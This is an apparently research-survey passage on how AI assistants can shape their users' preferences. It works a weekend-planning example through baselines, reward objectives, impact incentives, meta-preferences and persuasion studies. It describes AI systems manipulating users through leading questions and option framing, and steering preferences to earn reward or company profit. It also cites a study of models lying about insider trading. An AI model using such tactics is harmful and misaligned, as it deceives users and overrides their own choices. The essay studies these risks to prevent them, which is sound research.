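Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a more careful comparison. In a stock-trading simulation, a model that has traded on inside information can protect its gains by denying it, but a model that hasn't done so gains nothing by falsely confessing. A model that favours only the profitable falsehood gives evidence of deception, while one that favours both may just be unreliable. A developer could check whether the weekend assistant falsely reports trail closures more often than museum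 closures. Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour lacked the supposed mechanism, but that in other cases what the recipient knew did affect a model's preference for misleading them.

### Informing or bypassing reason

Even with perfect knowledge of the facts, an assistant can't cleanly separate informing a user from influencing them. A true statement can rightly change what a person wants, as it does for the mistaken hiker. But asking whether someone really wants to spend the weekend in the mud both tells them that the trail may be muddy and makes hiking sound unpleasant. The question affects both their belief and their goal, and they may not be able to say which effect changed their mind.

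One proposal is to judge a message by how it persuades. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which offers arguments that a person can examine, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how they make decisions. Someone who has been persuaded rationally understands why they changed their mind and can endorse the change. A developer can use this distinction to allow corrections without anyone having to rank the preferences that result. Users also get some protection from the assistant's mistakes, because they can check its stated reasons.

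But it is hard to say what bypassing reason means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that if it means something like subliminal advertising, then guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration don't count, although people commonly call them manipulative. Defining manipulation as hidden influence doesn't solve this, since nagging is hard not to notice. Lies don't fit well either, because they often rely on the victim's reasoning. A hiker who changes plans after being falsely told that the trail is closed is drawing a sensible conclusion from a false premise.

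*Interpersonal Manipulation* considers such counterexamples crippling. It describes a rival view that manipulation is trickery, an attempt to get someone to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. This view covers lies and misplaced guilt, but the paper argues that it also fails.

Some influence on the user is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate, or at least mention one first, and patients seem more likely to agree when they hear about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes the conclusion, drawn by some defenders of such "nudges", that choosing the wording deliberately is therefore harmless. Passengers on a crowded subway can't help bumping into each other, it argues, but this doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival out of the door. The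 incentive approach relies on much the same distinction between unavoidable and deliberate influence. It can't make wording neutral, but it can stop rewarding an assistant for choosing words for their effect on the user.

A developer might do this by scoring each message as if the assistant had stated the same facts plainly. Telling the mistaken hiker that the museum is open would keep its full score, while the question about mud would score only as much as a plain remark about trail conditions. The assistant would still choose which facts to mention, and Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no bright line between rational persuasion and manipulation. A relevance rule could require the assistant to mention any fact that would change the user's request, whichever option the fact favored. But if learning about the mud would make the user choose the museum,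 and learning about the wildflowers as well would make them choose the trail again, the rule has to apply to the facts in combination, and someone has to decide when the user knows enough.

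## When a user changes their mind, which preference should count?

People change their minds during conversations for many reasons, and the assistant is only one of them. Suppose two users start out wanting a hike. The first checks the weather while chatting, sees a storm forecast and decides on a city trip. The second decides on a city trip because the assistant asked whether they really wanted to spend the weekend in the mud. Both are asking for a city trip by the time the assistant writes its plan. The partial cut scores that plan by the baseline preference, which so far has been what each user originally wanted, so both should get a hiking plan. That seems wrong for the first user.

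### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues tried three ways of filling in the ignored preference in their recommender experiment, and each requires different knowledge. They consider it most principled to simulate a default policy that the designer trusts, but this takes a good simulation of the whole system. A rule for natural change only requires knowing how preferences tend to move by themselves. Freezing the present value requires only a record of it, but this works only if the preference would hardly have changed anyway. (All three remove the incentive to influence the preference, as long as the value doesn't depend on the message being scored.)

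A simulation would work out what the user would want by now if the assistant had sent default messages instead. A rule might be that 80 percent of hikers switch to the city when they see a storm forecast. Freezing the preference would keep whatever the user wanted earlier.

The developer also has to decide when the baseline starts. Farquhar and colleagues' formulas start from the state at the current decision, so the baseline moves forward every time the assistant writes a message. A developer could instead start it at the first message and leave it there. For the two users, the choices work out like this:

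| Baseline | User who saw the forecast | User who got the leading question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen at the start | Hike, so a hiking plan | Hike, so a hiking plan |
| Renewed every turn | City, so a city plan | City, so a city plan |
| Simulated from the start | City, so a city plan | Hike, so a hiking plan |

(The 80 percent rule, applied from the start, gives the same plans as the simulation. For the first user, a city plan would score 0.8 and a hiking plan 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.)

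With a frozen baseline, the assistant plans a hike in a storm and scores 0.5 for it. Over a longer period, an out-of-date picture of the user can also influence what the user values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models assistants that learn their users' values at different speeds, and the slow learners pull users back towards values they used to hold.

Renewing the baseline lets people change their minds, but it also lets the assistant's leading question change the preference used to score its own plan. Steering still gains nothing if the developer scores the first message with the preference held at "hike" until the end of the conversation. But if the developer renews the baseline at every turn and trains the assistant on the total score, the plan counts as a success with someone who wants a city trip, and the leading question earns 0.95 again.

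Side effects on users' preferences can also add up even when the assistant isn't rewarded for them. If each message turned 5 percent of the remaining hikers towards the city, about 40 percent would have switched after ten messages. Renewing the baseline at each turn would make all of these changes part of it.

The simulated baseline rightly treats the two users differently, but only if the simulation includes the forecast and accurately predicts the first user's reaction. The baseline also gives the second user a plan they no longer want. As with mistaken beliefs, a developer could use the baseline only for scoring and require the assistant to deliver what the user asks for.

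### What counts as doing nothing

The first user found the forecast without help. If the assistant had mentioned it, the result would depend on the default:

- If the default is silence, the user might never have heard about the storm, so the baseline preference is still a hike.
- A generic city plan wouldn't mention the storm either, and seeing one might make the city more attractive.
- A neutral question might get the user to think about the weekend and check the weather.
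- A careful human adviser would have mentioned the storm, so the baseline preference is a city trip.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes a similar point about measuring influence. It suggests that minimal intervention may be the right comparison in some settings, but a human tutor may be better in education.

Using a careful adviser's message as the default seems to produce the most sensible preference, but it gives the assistant no reason to offer that advice, because the assistant gets credit for the message without sending it. The same problem arose when the full cut used a neutral question as its default. Someone also has to decide what a careful adviser would say, which brings back some of the judgments that path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

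Even a conversation designed to be neutral can change what people care about. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed set of considerations drawn from the same models. The researchers told the chatbots to support people's reasoning without making recommendations or promoting any values. Compared with reading, the conversations shifted people's priorities from social goals towards personal ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot.

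The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without a chatbot. A developer who records a baseline preference right after a conversation might therefore record one of its temporary effects. Waiting won't always help, though. In the experiments in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the effects persisted when chatbots pushed people's moral judgments in a chosen direction.

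### When the reward function itself can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues treat the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They use a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a fixed reward function. In the dynamic version, the reward function depends on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they judge what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the state of the world, s:

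$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same action can therefore be good under one θ and bad under another. If one policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the system can follow it. Otherwise the situation is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to choose which θ counts.

In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates being shown one at −100. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates being shown the next one at +100. If the system stops showing them to him, he goes back to not wanting to see them.

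If Bob's opinion at each moment counts, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. If only his final opinion counts, showing him one theory is enough. If his initial opinion counts, the system leaves him alone, but only because he started uninterested. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he lost interest. Retraining the system on his latest preferences might not help, since he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

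Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Which preference counts | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's preference at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Their preference at the end | Ignores everything they wanted earlier, so it rewards influence even more freely |
| Initial reward | Their preference at the start | Can lock that preference in |
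| Natural shifts reward | What they would have wanted at each step without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Their preference at each step, if it develops as it would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Their preference now, counting only the next step | Misses later costs and makes the system less capable |
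| Privileged reward | One preference that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable preference, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The frozen baseline corresponds to initial reward, and the simulated one corresponds to natural shifts reward, the category in which the paper places Farquhar and colleagues' work. Renewing the baseline each turn and training on the total is close to real-time reward. A myopic assistant wouldn't steer the user, but it wouldn't ask questions either, because asking carries a penalty of 0.05 now and helps only later.

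The analysis of time horizons makes real-time reward look worse for an assistant that people use for years. The paper proves, for a simple class of cases, that if a changed person would give a higher average reward than the original person ever could, changing them always gives the assistant more reward over a long enough horizon. Suppose talking a hiker out of hiking annoyed them enough to lose the assistant 2 points, but city plans then earned it an extra 0.5 every weekend. The assistant's total reward would be higher from the fifth weekend on.

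Carroll and colleagues also find that initial and natural shifts reward can lead to influence, although Farquhar and colleagues proved that their baselines remove the incentive. The two papers use "incentive" differently. Farquhar and colleagues ask whether the system gains by using the user's preference as a means, whereas Carroll and colleagues ask whether every optimal policy changes how the preference develops, even as a side effect.

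These approaches can give different results, as a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. With encouragement he would become one, and would then hate it. The initial reward and the natural shifts reward both favour encouraging him, because he has the ambition at the start and would have kept it without the system. Under either reward, the system doesn't gain from his change of mind, but his unhappiness doesn't count either. A renewed baseline would at least take his complaints into account.

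ParetoUD is meant to guarantee that no version of the person ends up worse off than if the system had done nothing. In the weekend example, this requirement rules out some surprising options. Suppose a user wants a hike, but a leading question could make them prefer the city, and doing nothing means sending a generic city plan. The hiker rates that plan at 0 and a neutral question followed by a hiking plan at 0.45. The city lover they could become rates the same two options at 1 and −0.05. ParetoUD therefore rejects the neutral question and the hiking plan the user wants, because of a preference that the user doesn't have and would acquire only through manipulation.

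Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. This doesn't rule out a ninth that avoids both problems, and toy examples show that an objective can fail without showing how often it would. But the examples assume perfect knowledge of people's preferences and how they change, so better data alone wouldn't solve the problem. The mathematics can't fully solve it either, because the numbers in Bob's example could also describe a good teacher who led him from dreading piano lessons to loving them. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in the way people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled these questions.

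### Limiting influence instead

Kanwal and Tran reply that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so a developer should limit it rather than look for an objective that prevents it entirely. They agree that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints. It should avoid setting short-term wants against deeper values, leave the person satisfied in retrospect, keep its influence within limits, avoid making the person's factual beliefs less accurate, and preserve their options when its estimate of what they want is uncertain.

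The limit on influence compares the person's expected preference under the system's policy π with the expected preference under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here d measures distance. One cap applies to each step and another to the total. In the weekend example, a natural measure is the change in the share of users who want a city trip. A leading question that converts a fraction q of the hikers raises that share from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4q, so with a cap of 0.1 the assistant could convert up to a quarter of them.

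A cap of this kind allows some gradual change, which the eight objectives mostly handle badly, but it doesn't distinguish between good and bad influence. Telling hikers about a storm uses up as much of the allowance as steering them does, unless the baseline policy would have told them too. The cap can also miss large changes because it compares averages. A message that turned three quarters of the hikers towards the city and half the city lovers towards hiking would leave the share of city lovers at 0.6.

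The constraint on retrospective satisfaction has the same weakness as final reward. It relies on the person's judgment at the end, and a hiker who has been converted to city trips is happy with the one they took. The other constraints have to rule out that case. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline policy or the size of the limits, and they acknowledge that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

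*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that an assistant that adapts to each instruction, but adds up its rewards across them, has a reason to talk users into giving easier instructions. The paper suggests a different objective, under which the assistant can't compare outcomes across different instructions. It would rank plans for a user who wants a hike and, separately, plans for a user who wants a city trip, but wouldn't rank either situation above the other. It would still prefer a neutral question to an immediate city plan, since neither changes what the user wants. It would have no preference between the neutral question and one that persuades a user who wants a hike to want a city trip instead. The paper says it isn't clear how to build such an assistant at scale.

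### Asking users how they want to change

None of these approaches accounts for whether the user welcomes the change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, make this objection to Farquhar and colleagues: "Causal analysis alone won't cut it." Some people like how a recommender changes their taste, and an objective that ignores every such change treats them the same as people who don't.

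A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. They may be glad to acquire a taste by trying new things, but object to a company giving them the same taste to sell them something. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

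This would distinguish sensibly between the two hikers. Most people would presumably want to hear about a storm, and few would agree to let an assistant talk them out of hiking because it is better at planning city trips. It would also let an assistant help someone who asks to be persuaded, such as a person who wants to enjoy the outdoors more.

But an assistant that can change preferences may also be able to change meta-preferences. It could first persuade a user that it is good to be open-minded about city trips, and then ask permission to argue for one. Ashton and Franklin accept that this could happen and leave open how easy it would be. If third-order preferences were used to protect meta-preferences, they would need protection too, and so would the preferences at every level above them.

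The developer could stop the regress by choosing a baseline for the meta-preference, but would then have to decide again whether to freeze, renew or simulate it. Freezing may do less harm at this level, because meta-preferences seem to change more slowly. In Ashton and Franklin's example, walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish too.

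*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that meta-preferences are unavoidable. The usual alternative is to serve the preferences a person would have with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. This also relies on a meta-preference, because those preferences deserve priority only if the person cares about being informed and unhurried. Any standard for good preference change therefore has to draw on meta-preferences, but a training process may not be able to measure them without changing them. Asking someone whether they would like to be more adventurous, for example, may make them a little more so.

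### Choices that users regret

People often choose things they would rather not choose, even before anyone influences them. A baseline built from those choices will be wrong from the start, whether the developer freezes, renews or simulates it. The examples so far have avoided this problem by assuming that uninfluenced users ask for what they want.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user with two parts. A deliberate part decides whether to engage with something, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement, as when a therapy chatbot keeps people talking by affirming whatever they say, even if this delays their progress. Users can teach the algorithm what they really want by refusing the tempting option, but they give up some immediate enjoyment each time.

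If r(a) is the value to the user of the tempting option and r(b) the value of the better one, refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. When other users' behaviour strongly favours the tempting option, the horizon τ has to satisfy

$$\tau > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

If the better option is worth 1 and the tempting one 0.8, the user has to look more than five steps ahead. Users with shorter horizons go along with what the algorithm favors. The closer the two options are in value, the further ahead the user has to look.

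A button for expressing disinterest makes it easier for users to tell the algorithm what they want, even if pressing it lowers their payoff. They don't have to give up the tempting option completely. Suppose that option holds people's attention twice as long and pressing the button lowers the user's payoff by 0.1. By Shirali's formula, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. An assistant's neutral question might help in a similar way, if users answer it more thoughtfully than they choose between options.

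Conversations with real assistants provide some evidence of the same conflict. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to judgments that weren't authentically their own, or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

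(The ratings don't prove that users were wrong to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what happened next, and they note that some people may simply want to defer to an assistant.)

People sometimes regret what they preferred at first, which suggests waiting longer before asking them what they think. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on immediate reactions misses gradual harms. It cites a year-long study in which AI made cancer specialists more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. It also warns against replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare, because people and cultures disagree about what a good life is. *Position* (2026) adds a practical obstacle: platforms rarely observe whether a conversation helped with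 the user's original problem.

Waiting for regret can also miss successful influence, because the user may never regret the change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well, and Alice ends up content.

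If the baseline is frozen at Alice's first request, the assistant refuses the fast food, even if her doctor has since told her that the diet is unnecessary. If the baseline is renewed when she asks for fast food, her first request has no force in the situation she made it for. Hers is one of the easier cases for meta-preferences, because she stated in words, before the temptation arose, a preference about her future preferences. The assistant could ask her at the outset how long the instruction should last and what would be a good reason to drop it.

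## Can a question be asked without shaping the answer?

Letting users say how they want to change helps only if asking them doesn't change their answer. The partial cut doesn't guarantee this, because it removes the reward for steering but leaves the leading question tied with the neutral one at 0.75. Something else has to determine which one the assistant asks.

### Steering for 0.03 points

So far, both questions have had a penalty of 0.05. But a leading question may take less of the user's time, since "do you really want to spend the weekend in the mud?" needs only a yes or a no. Suppose its penalty is 0.02.

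| First message | Score under the partial cut | Real result, judged by what users originally wanted | Users who change their minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City plan at once | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| Neutral question (costs 0.05) | 0.75 | 0.75 | None |
| Leading question (costs 0.02) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 40 percent |

The assistant now asks the leading question, and every hiker ends up wanting a city trip, although the assistant gains nothing from the change. The score of 0.78 is also misleading, because it is calculated as if hikers still asked for a hike and got one, when they actually say "city" and get a city plan. Users would have been better off, by their original preferences, if the assistant had asked nothing.

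The size of a leading question's advantage doesn't affect the size of its side effect. The question would convert just as many hikers if it were better by only 0.001.

The partial cut still removes any reason to give anything up to influence the user. An online discussion of the redesigned recommendation feed gives an example. A feed shows five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click a cat post with 50 percent probability and a panda post with 40 percent, but anyone who clicks one panda post becomes a panda fan and clicks all the rest. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get 0.97. If the system has to predict clicks from users' original interests, it predicts only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats. But if the first panda post had attracted 51 percent of users, the same system would have shown pandas and turned users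 into panda fans by accident.

### An objection from a mobile game

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a more serious version of the problem in 2021, in response to the redesigned feed. They argued that a system with no control incentive on a variable can still systematically influence it if the variable shares information with the score, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other.

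One example is a mobile game that sells weapons. One patented method matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, attributes the loss to the item, and buys it. A developer could remove the incentive to do this by having the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the items, so that it gains nothing by changing how the player ranks them.

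This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The newcomer learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent carries, and only the ranking of the two swords differs. With that ranking held at its original value, the system expects the newcomer to buy the cheaper sword either way.

If the opponent uses an equally flashy mace instead of the sword, watching them also teaches the newcomer how to fight with a mace, so the newcomer's knowledge changes along with their ranking. The system has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned to fight with a mace but still ranked the two weapons equally. Its data include no such player, so they fit equally well with players buying maces because they rank them higher or because they know how to use them. If the system learns the second explanation, holding the ranking fixed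 makes no difference, and it keeps matching newcomers with mace fighters.

A few players might show the missing combination, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then use that artist's behavior to decide how to treat everyone.

The weekend assistant could make the same mistake. The leading question makes hiking less appealing, and it also mentions the mud. Suppose the assistant has learned that users who have heard about the mud are happy with city plans. After a leading question, it will predict a score of 1 for every city plan, even with the preference held at "hike", so the leading question scores 0.95 again (or 0.98 at the lower cost). This happens even though the developer chose the right objective, because the assistant has learned the wrong model of it.

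Everitt and colleagues agreed that an agent may still influence a variable even without a control incentive on it. They replied that the concept was meant to capture what an agent uses as a means to its goal, and they renamed it "instrumental control incentive" to make that clear. Armstrong thought the problem wasn't limited to side effects, because a system that relies on a proxy can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose. Everitt and colleagues granted that there might be subtleties on this point.

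Another participant suggested holding the player's knowledge fixed too. That would remove the proxy, but each extra variable held fixed leaves the system with one less thing it could properly respond to. An assistant that got no credit for anything a user learned would have no reason to mention that the trail is open.

### Impact incentives

Carey later gave the side-effect problem a concept of its own. An *impact incentive* is present when every optimal policy moves a variable away from where some baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the agent benefits from the change. In symbols, there is an impact incentive on W relative to a baseline policy π′ if every optimal policy π satisfies

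$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$$

for some setting ε of the chance terms, where δ measures distance and c is a threshold above zero. Carey's example is a recommender that offers persuasive videos because users would rather click on them anyway, even before the videos have changed anyone.

In the weekend example, let the baseline policy be to send a city plan at once, and let δ be 1 if the user's preference has changed and 0 if it hasn't. When the leading question costs 0.02, every optimal policy asks it, and δ is 1 for every hiker, so there is an impact incentive on the preference for any threshold below 1. When both questions cost 0.05, the neutral question is also optimal and changes nobody, so there is no impact incentive. (This isn't much comfort in practice, because an assistant facing a tie may still pick the leading question.)

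The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is easy to meet. A diagram allows an impact incentive on a variable exactly when both the variable and some utility node are downstream of the decision. There doesn't need to be a path from the variable to the utility node.

To apply this to the partial cut, the diagram must show both the baseline preference, which affects the score, and the actual preference, which the message can change. The actual preference has no arrow to the score, so the assistant can't have an instrumental control incentive over it. But the message affects both the actual preference and the score, so an impact incentive is possible. The same is true of almost any assistant that talks to people and is scored on the results. The graph can therefore show that an assistant has no motive to steer, but it can rarely rule out that the assistant will steer anyway.

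### Why safety depends on stability

Removing an assistant's incentive to shape its user's preferences doesn't guarantee that it won't change them by accident. That guarantee has to come from the stability of the preferences. Farquhar and colleagues explain this with a distinction from computing. If a website makes people type out a full command before they delete a project, it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. A secret password does both. Removing an incentive protects against deliberate damage, so it works best for things that are hard to damage by accident and easy to damage on purpose.

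They link stability to Armstrong and Gorman's objection and point out that earlier proposals, including frozen preference models and counterfactual reward functions, implicitly relied on the same assumption.

A state is unstable if even one ordinary behaviour has a bad result, so observing many harmless behaviours cannot prove that it is stable. If someone can harm a state on purpose, an agent that happened to do the same thing by chance would harm it too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". They suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since most people already meet influences from many directions and can think critically about them. In their recommender simulation, users' tastes were unstable, since even random recommendations changed them.

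A preference for hiking this weekend seems less stable than a political view. Few people have ever had to defend such a preference, and some form one only when the assistant asks.

### What a question can do

Survey researchers have long known that questions affect answers, and they distinguish several ways in which this happens:

- The wording changes what people say. Someone who won't agree that a thing should be forbidden may still agree that it shouldn't be allowed.
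- Some people tend to say yes to whatever the interviewer puts to them.
- People without a settled preference work one out on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
- Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them a little more likely to do it.

The first two mainly distort the reply. The partial cut discourages this if the assistant knows about the distortion, because a misleading reply leads to a worse plan, but it doesn't discourage all distortions equally. Suppose a tenth of users say yes to any suggestion. If the assistant asks "would you like a city trip?", a tenth of the hikers get a city plan and each loses a plan worth 0.5, so the score is 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73. If it asks "would you like a hike?", a tenth of the city lovers get a hiking plan and each loses a plan worth 1, so the score is 0.75 − 0.06 = 0.69. Even with no aim of promoting city trips, an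 assistant that has to use one of these wordings will always suggest the city, because the resulting mistakes lower its score less.

The last two effects change the user, and the partial cut does not account for them. They also make the baseline preference harder to define. The new hiker who has never heard of lug depth has no original preference about it to protect, so any question that explains the term helps create the preference it asks about.

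Such effects don't need a leading question, as Rahman and colleagues' supposedly neutral chatbots showed.

### Dividing up the options

A question can also decide the outcome without changing any of the user's preferences. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models an assistant that steers only by how its questions group the options. The user doesn't know at first what each option is worth to them. Each question divides the remaining options into groups, and the user gets a sense of each group's average value and picks the best group. This continues until one option is left.

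Suppose a hike is worth 8 to the user, a swim in a lake 1, a museum 6 and a food market 5. If the assistant asks "city or outdoors?", the user compares the city average of 5.5 with the outdoor average of 4.5, picks the city, and ends up at the museum. If it asks "a hike, or something else?", the user compares 8 with an average of 4 and goes hiking. Both questions look neutral, and the user answers both honestly.

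An assistant that knew these values could bring about any option worth at least the overall average of 5, which rules out only the swim, by asking the user to choose between that option and all the others as a group. The user is unlikely to object, because Banchio and colleagues prove that users in their model never wish they had picked a different group at an earlier step. The user at the museum turned down "outdoors", which seemed worth 4.5, and got something worth 6.

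The assistant in the model doesn't know the user's values, but it knows how much each option earns the company that runs the assistant. Suppose three options earn the company 10, 10 and 1. An assistant that always proposes the first option first will do badly with some users. For example, a user who values the options at 0, 0.5 and 1 rejects the first, then prefers the third to the second, so the company earns 1. If the assistant had opened with the second option, this user would have been indifferent between it and the rest. The model assumes that an indifferent user accepts, so the company would have earned 10.

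Banchio and colleagues propose that the assistant randomise, opening with each of the two profitable options half the time. This guarantees the company at least 55 percent of what it could have earned by knowing the user's values in advance, compared with 10 percent for any fixed order. With n options, the guaranteed share is always more than 1/(n − 1).

In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, which persuades some customers and loses others. But the argument for randomising the order is based on the company's earnings. In the three-option example, the assistant never starts with the option that earns the company 1, even though it may be the user's favourite.

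The partial cut does better here because its score depends on what the user wants. For the user who values a hike at 8, asking "city or outdoors?" loses 2 points, and an assistant that knew this would avoid the question. An assistant that plans hikes badly has less reason to avoid it, since a hidden hike then loses it few points.

### How far deliberate persuasion goes

The largest measurements of AI influence come from experiments in which the AI is trying to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, on 6,923 people in total. In the first, people rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, raised agreement by 8.3 points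 more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48 percent of the people who started out opposed and talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

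These results show that political opinions can be manipulated, but not whether they are stable. They also can't be used to estimate how much an assistant influences people by accident.

The opinion experiments measure how far people move towards a position chosen in advance. Accidental influence has no assigned direction, so an assistant could push some users one way and some the other, and the average would not show it. Hackenburg and colleagues also use an ordinary chat with ChatGPT as their baseline. This is the right comparison for measuring persuasion, but it subtracts any influence that an ordinary chat has.

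The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information in a reply, and a one-line question has little room for information. But a question can also influence someone through what it assumes or leaves out, which these experiments didn't test.

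 A more direct test would give random groups of users different wordings of the same question, with no instruction to persuade, and compare what they go on to choose with the choices of a group that got no question. (The researchers couldn't first ask everyone what they wanted, since that would also be a question.)

### Open wording, random order and "neither"

Developers can borrow some precautions from survey design. The simplest is to ask an open question, such as "what would you like to do this weekend?", which names no option and so can't favour one. But some people answer vaguely. If a fraction s of the hikers do so and get a city plan, the score is 0.75 − 0.20s. The partial cut doesn't count the influence that an open question avoids, so it gives the assistant no reason to accept this loss. The developer would therefore have to require the open wording. An open question also does little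 for people who don't yet know their options.

Another precaution is to randomise the order in which a question names the options. Suppose that naming an option first persuades 5 percent of the users who leaned the other way. If the assistant always names the city first, the share of users who want a city trip rises from 60 to 62 percent. If it always names the hike first, the share falls to 57 percent. With a random order, the share averages 59.5 percent, so the overall bias nearly disappears. But the order still changes the minds of 2.5 percent of users on average, so randomising it does not protect each user from being influenced.

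Offering "neither" helps users who would rather stay at home and would otherwise have to give a misleading answer. Banchio and colleagues' model suggests that letting users actually leave also restrains the assistant. The assistant's best strategy is to show only the most profitable option when users can't leave and don't know what it is hiding. If they may leave for something better elsewhere, it does best by giving every option some chance of appearing, because hiding one risks losing the user. This restraint depends on the company losing money when a user leaves, so a "neither" that leads to another round of the same suggestions wouldn't provide it.

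All of these precautions apply to the question itself. An assistant could follow them and still mention the mud in the sentence before.

### Penalising change

A developer could instead count the side effect directly, by subtracting a penalty for changing what users want. Researchers call such a penalty an *impact measure*. Added to the partial cut, it gives

$$S(a) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(P_a, P_{\bar a})\big]$$

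where S is the score under the partial cut, P_a is what the user really wants after message a, P_ā is the baseline preference, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The cheaper leading question changes the minds of 40 percent of users, so it now scores 0.78 − 0.4λ. The neutral question still scores 0.75, and it wins if λ is above 0.075. A small penalty is enough because the partial cut has already removed the large reward for steering.

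The objection to an impact measure is that it makes the score depend on the user's actual preferences again. Carey points out that such a measure creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable it is meant to protect, because the agent gains by keeping that variable close to its baseline. An assistant scored this way has a reason to keep the user's preferences from changing.

Suppose the developer freezes the baseline at the start, and a hiker has a 30 percent chance of hearing about a concert from a friend and deciding on the city. This lowers the assistant's expected score by 0.3λ. If the assistant can prevent the change by talking down the concert, and doing so lowers its score by 0.05, it will interfere when λ is above about 0.17. Setting λ between 0.075 and 0.17 would therefore stop the leading question without giving the assistant a reason to interfere. But if talking down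 the concert lowers the score by only 0.02, the assistant gains by interfering once λ is above 0.067, and no value of λ prevents both the leading question and the interference.

Simulating the baseline solves this particular problem, since the friend would have mentioned the concert anyway. It doesn't help with changes that come from the conversation. The assistant is penalized when a user discovers an interest in birdwatching while chatting about trails, or when a hiker who thought the museum was closed learns that it is open, so it has a reason to keep the conversation dull.

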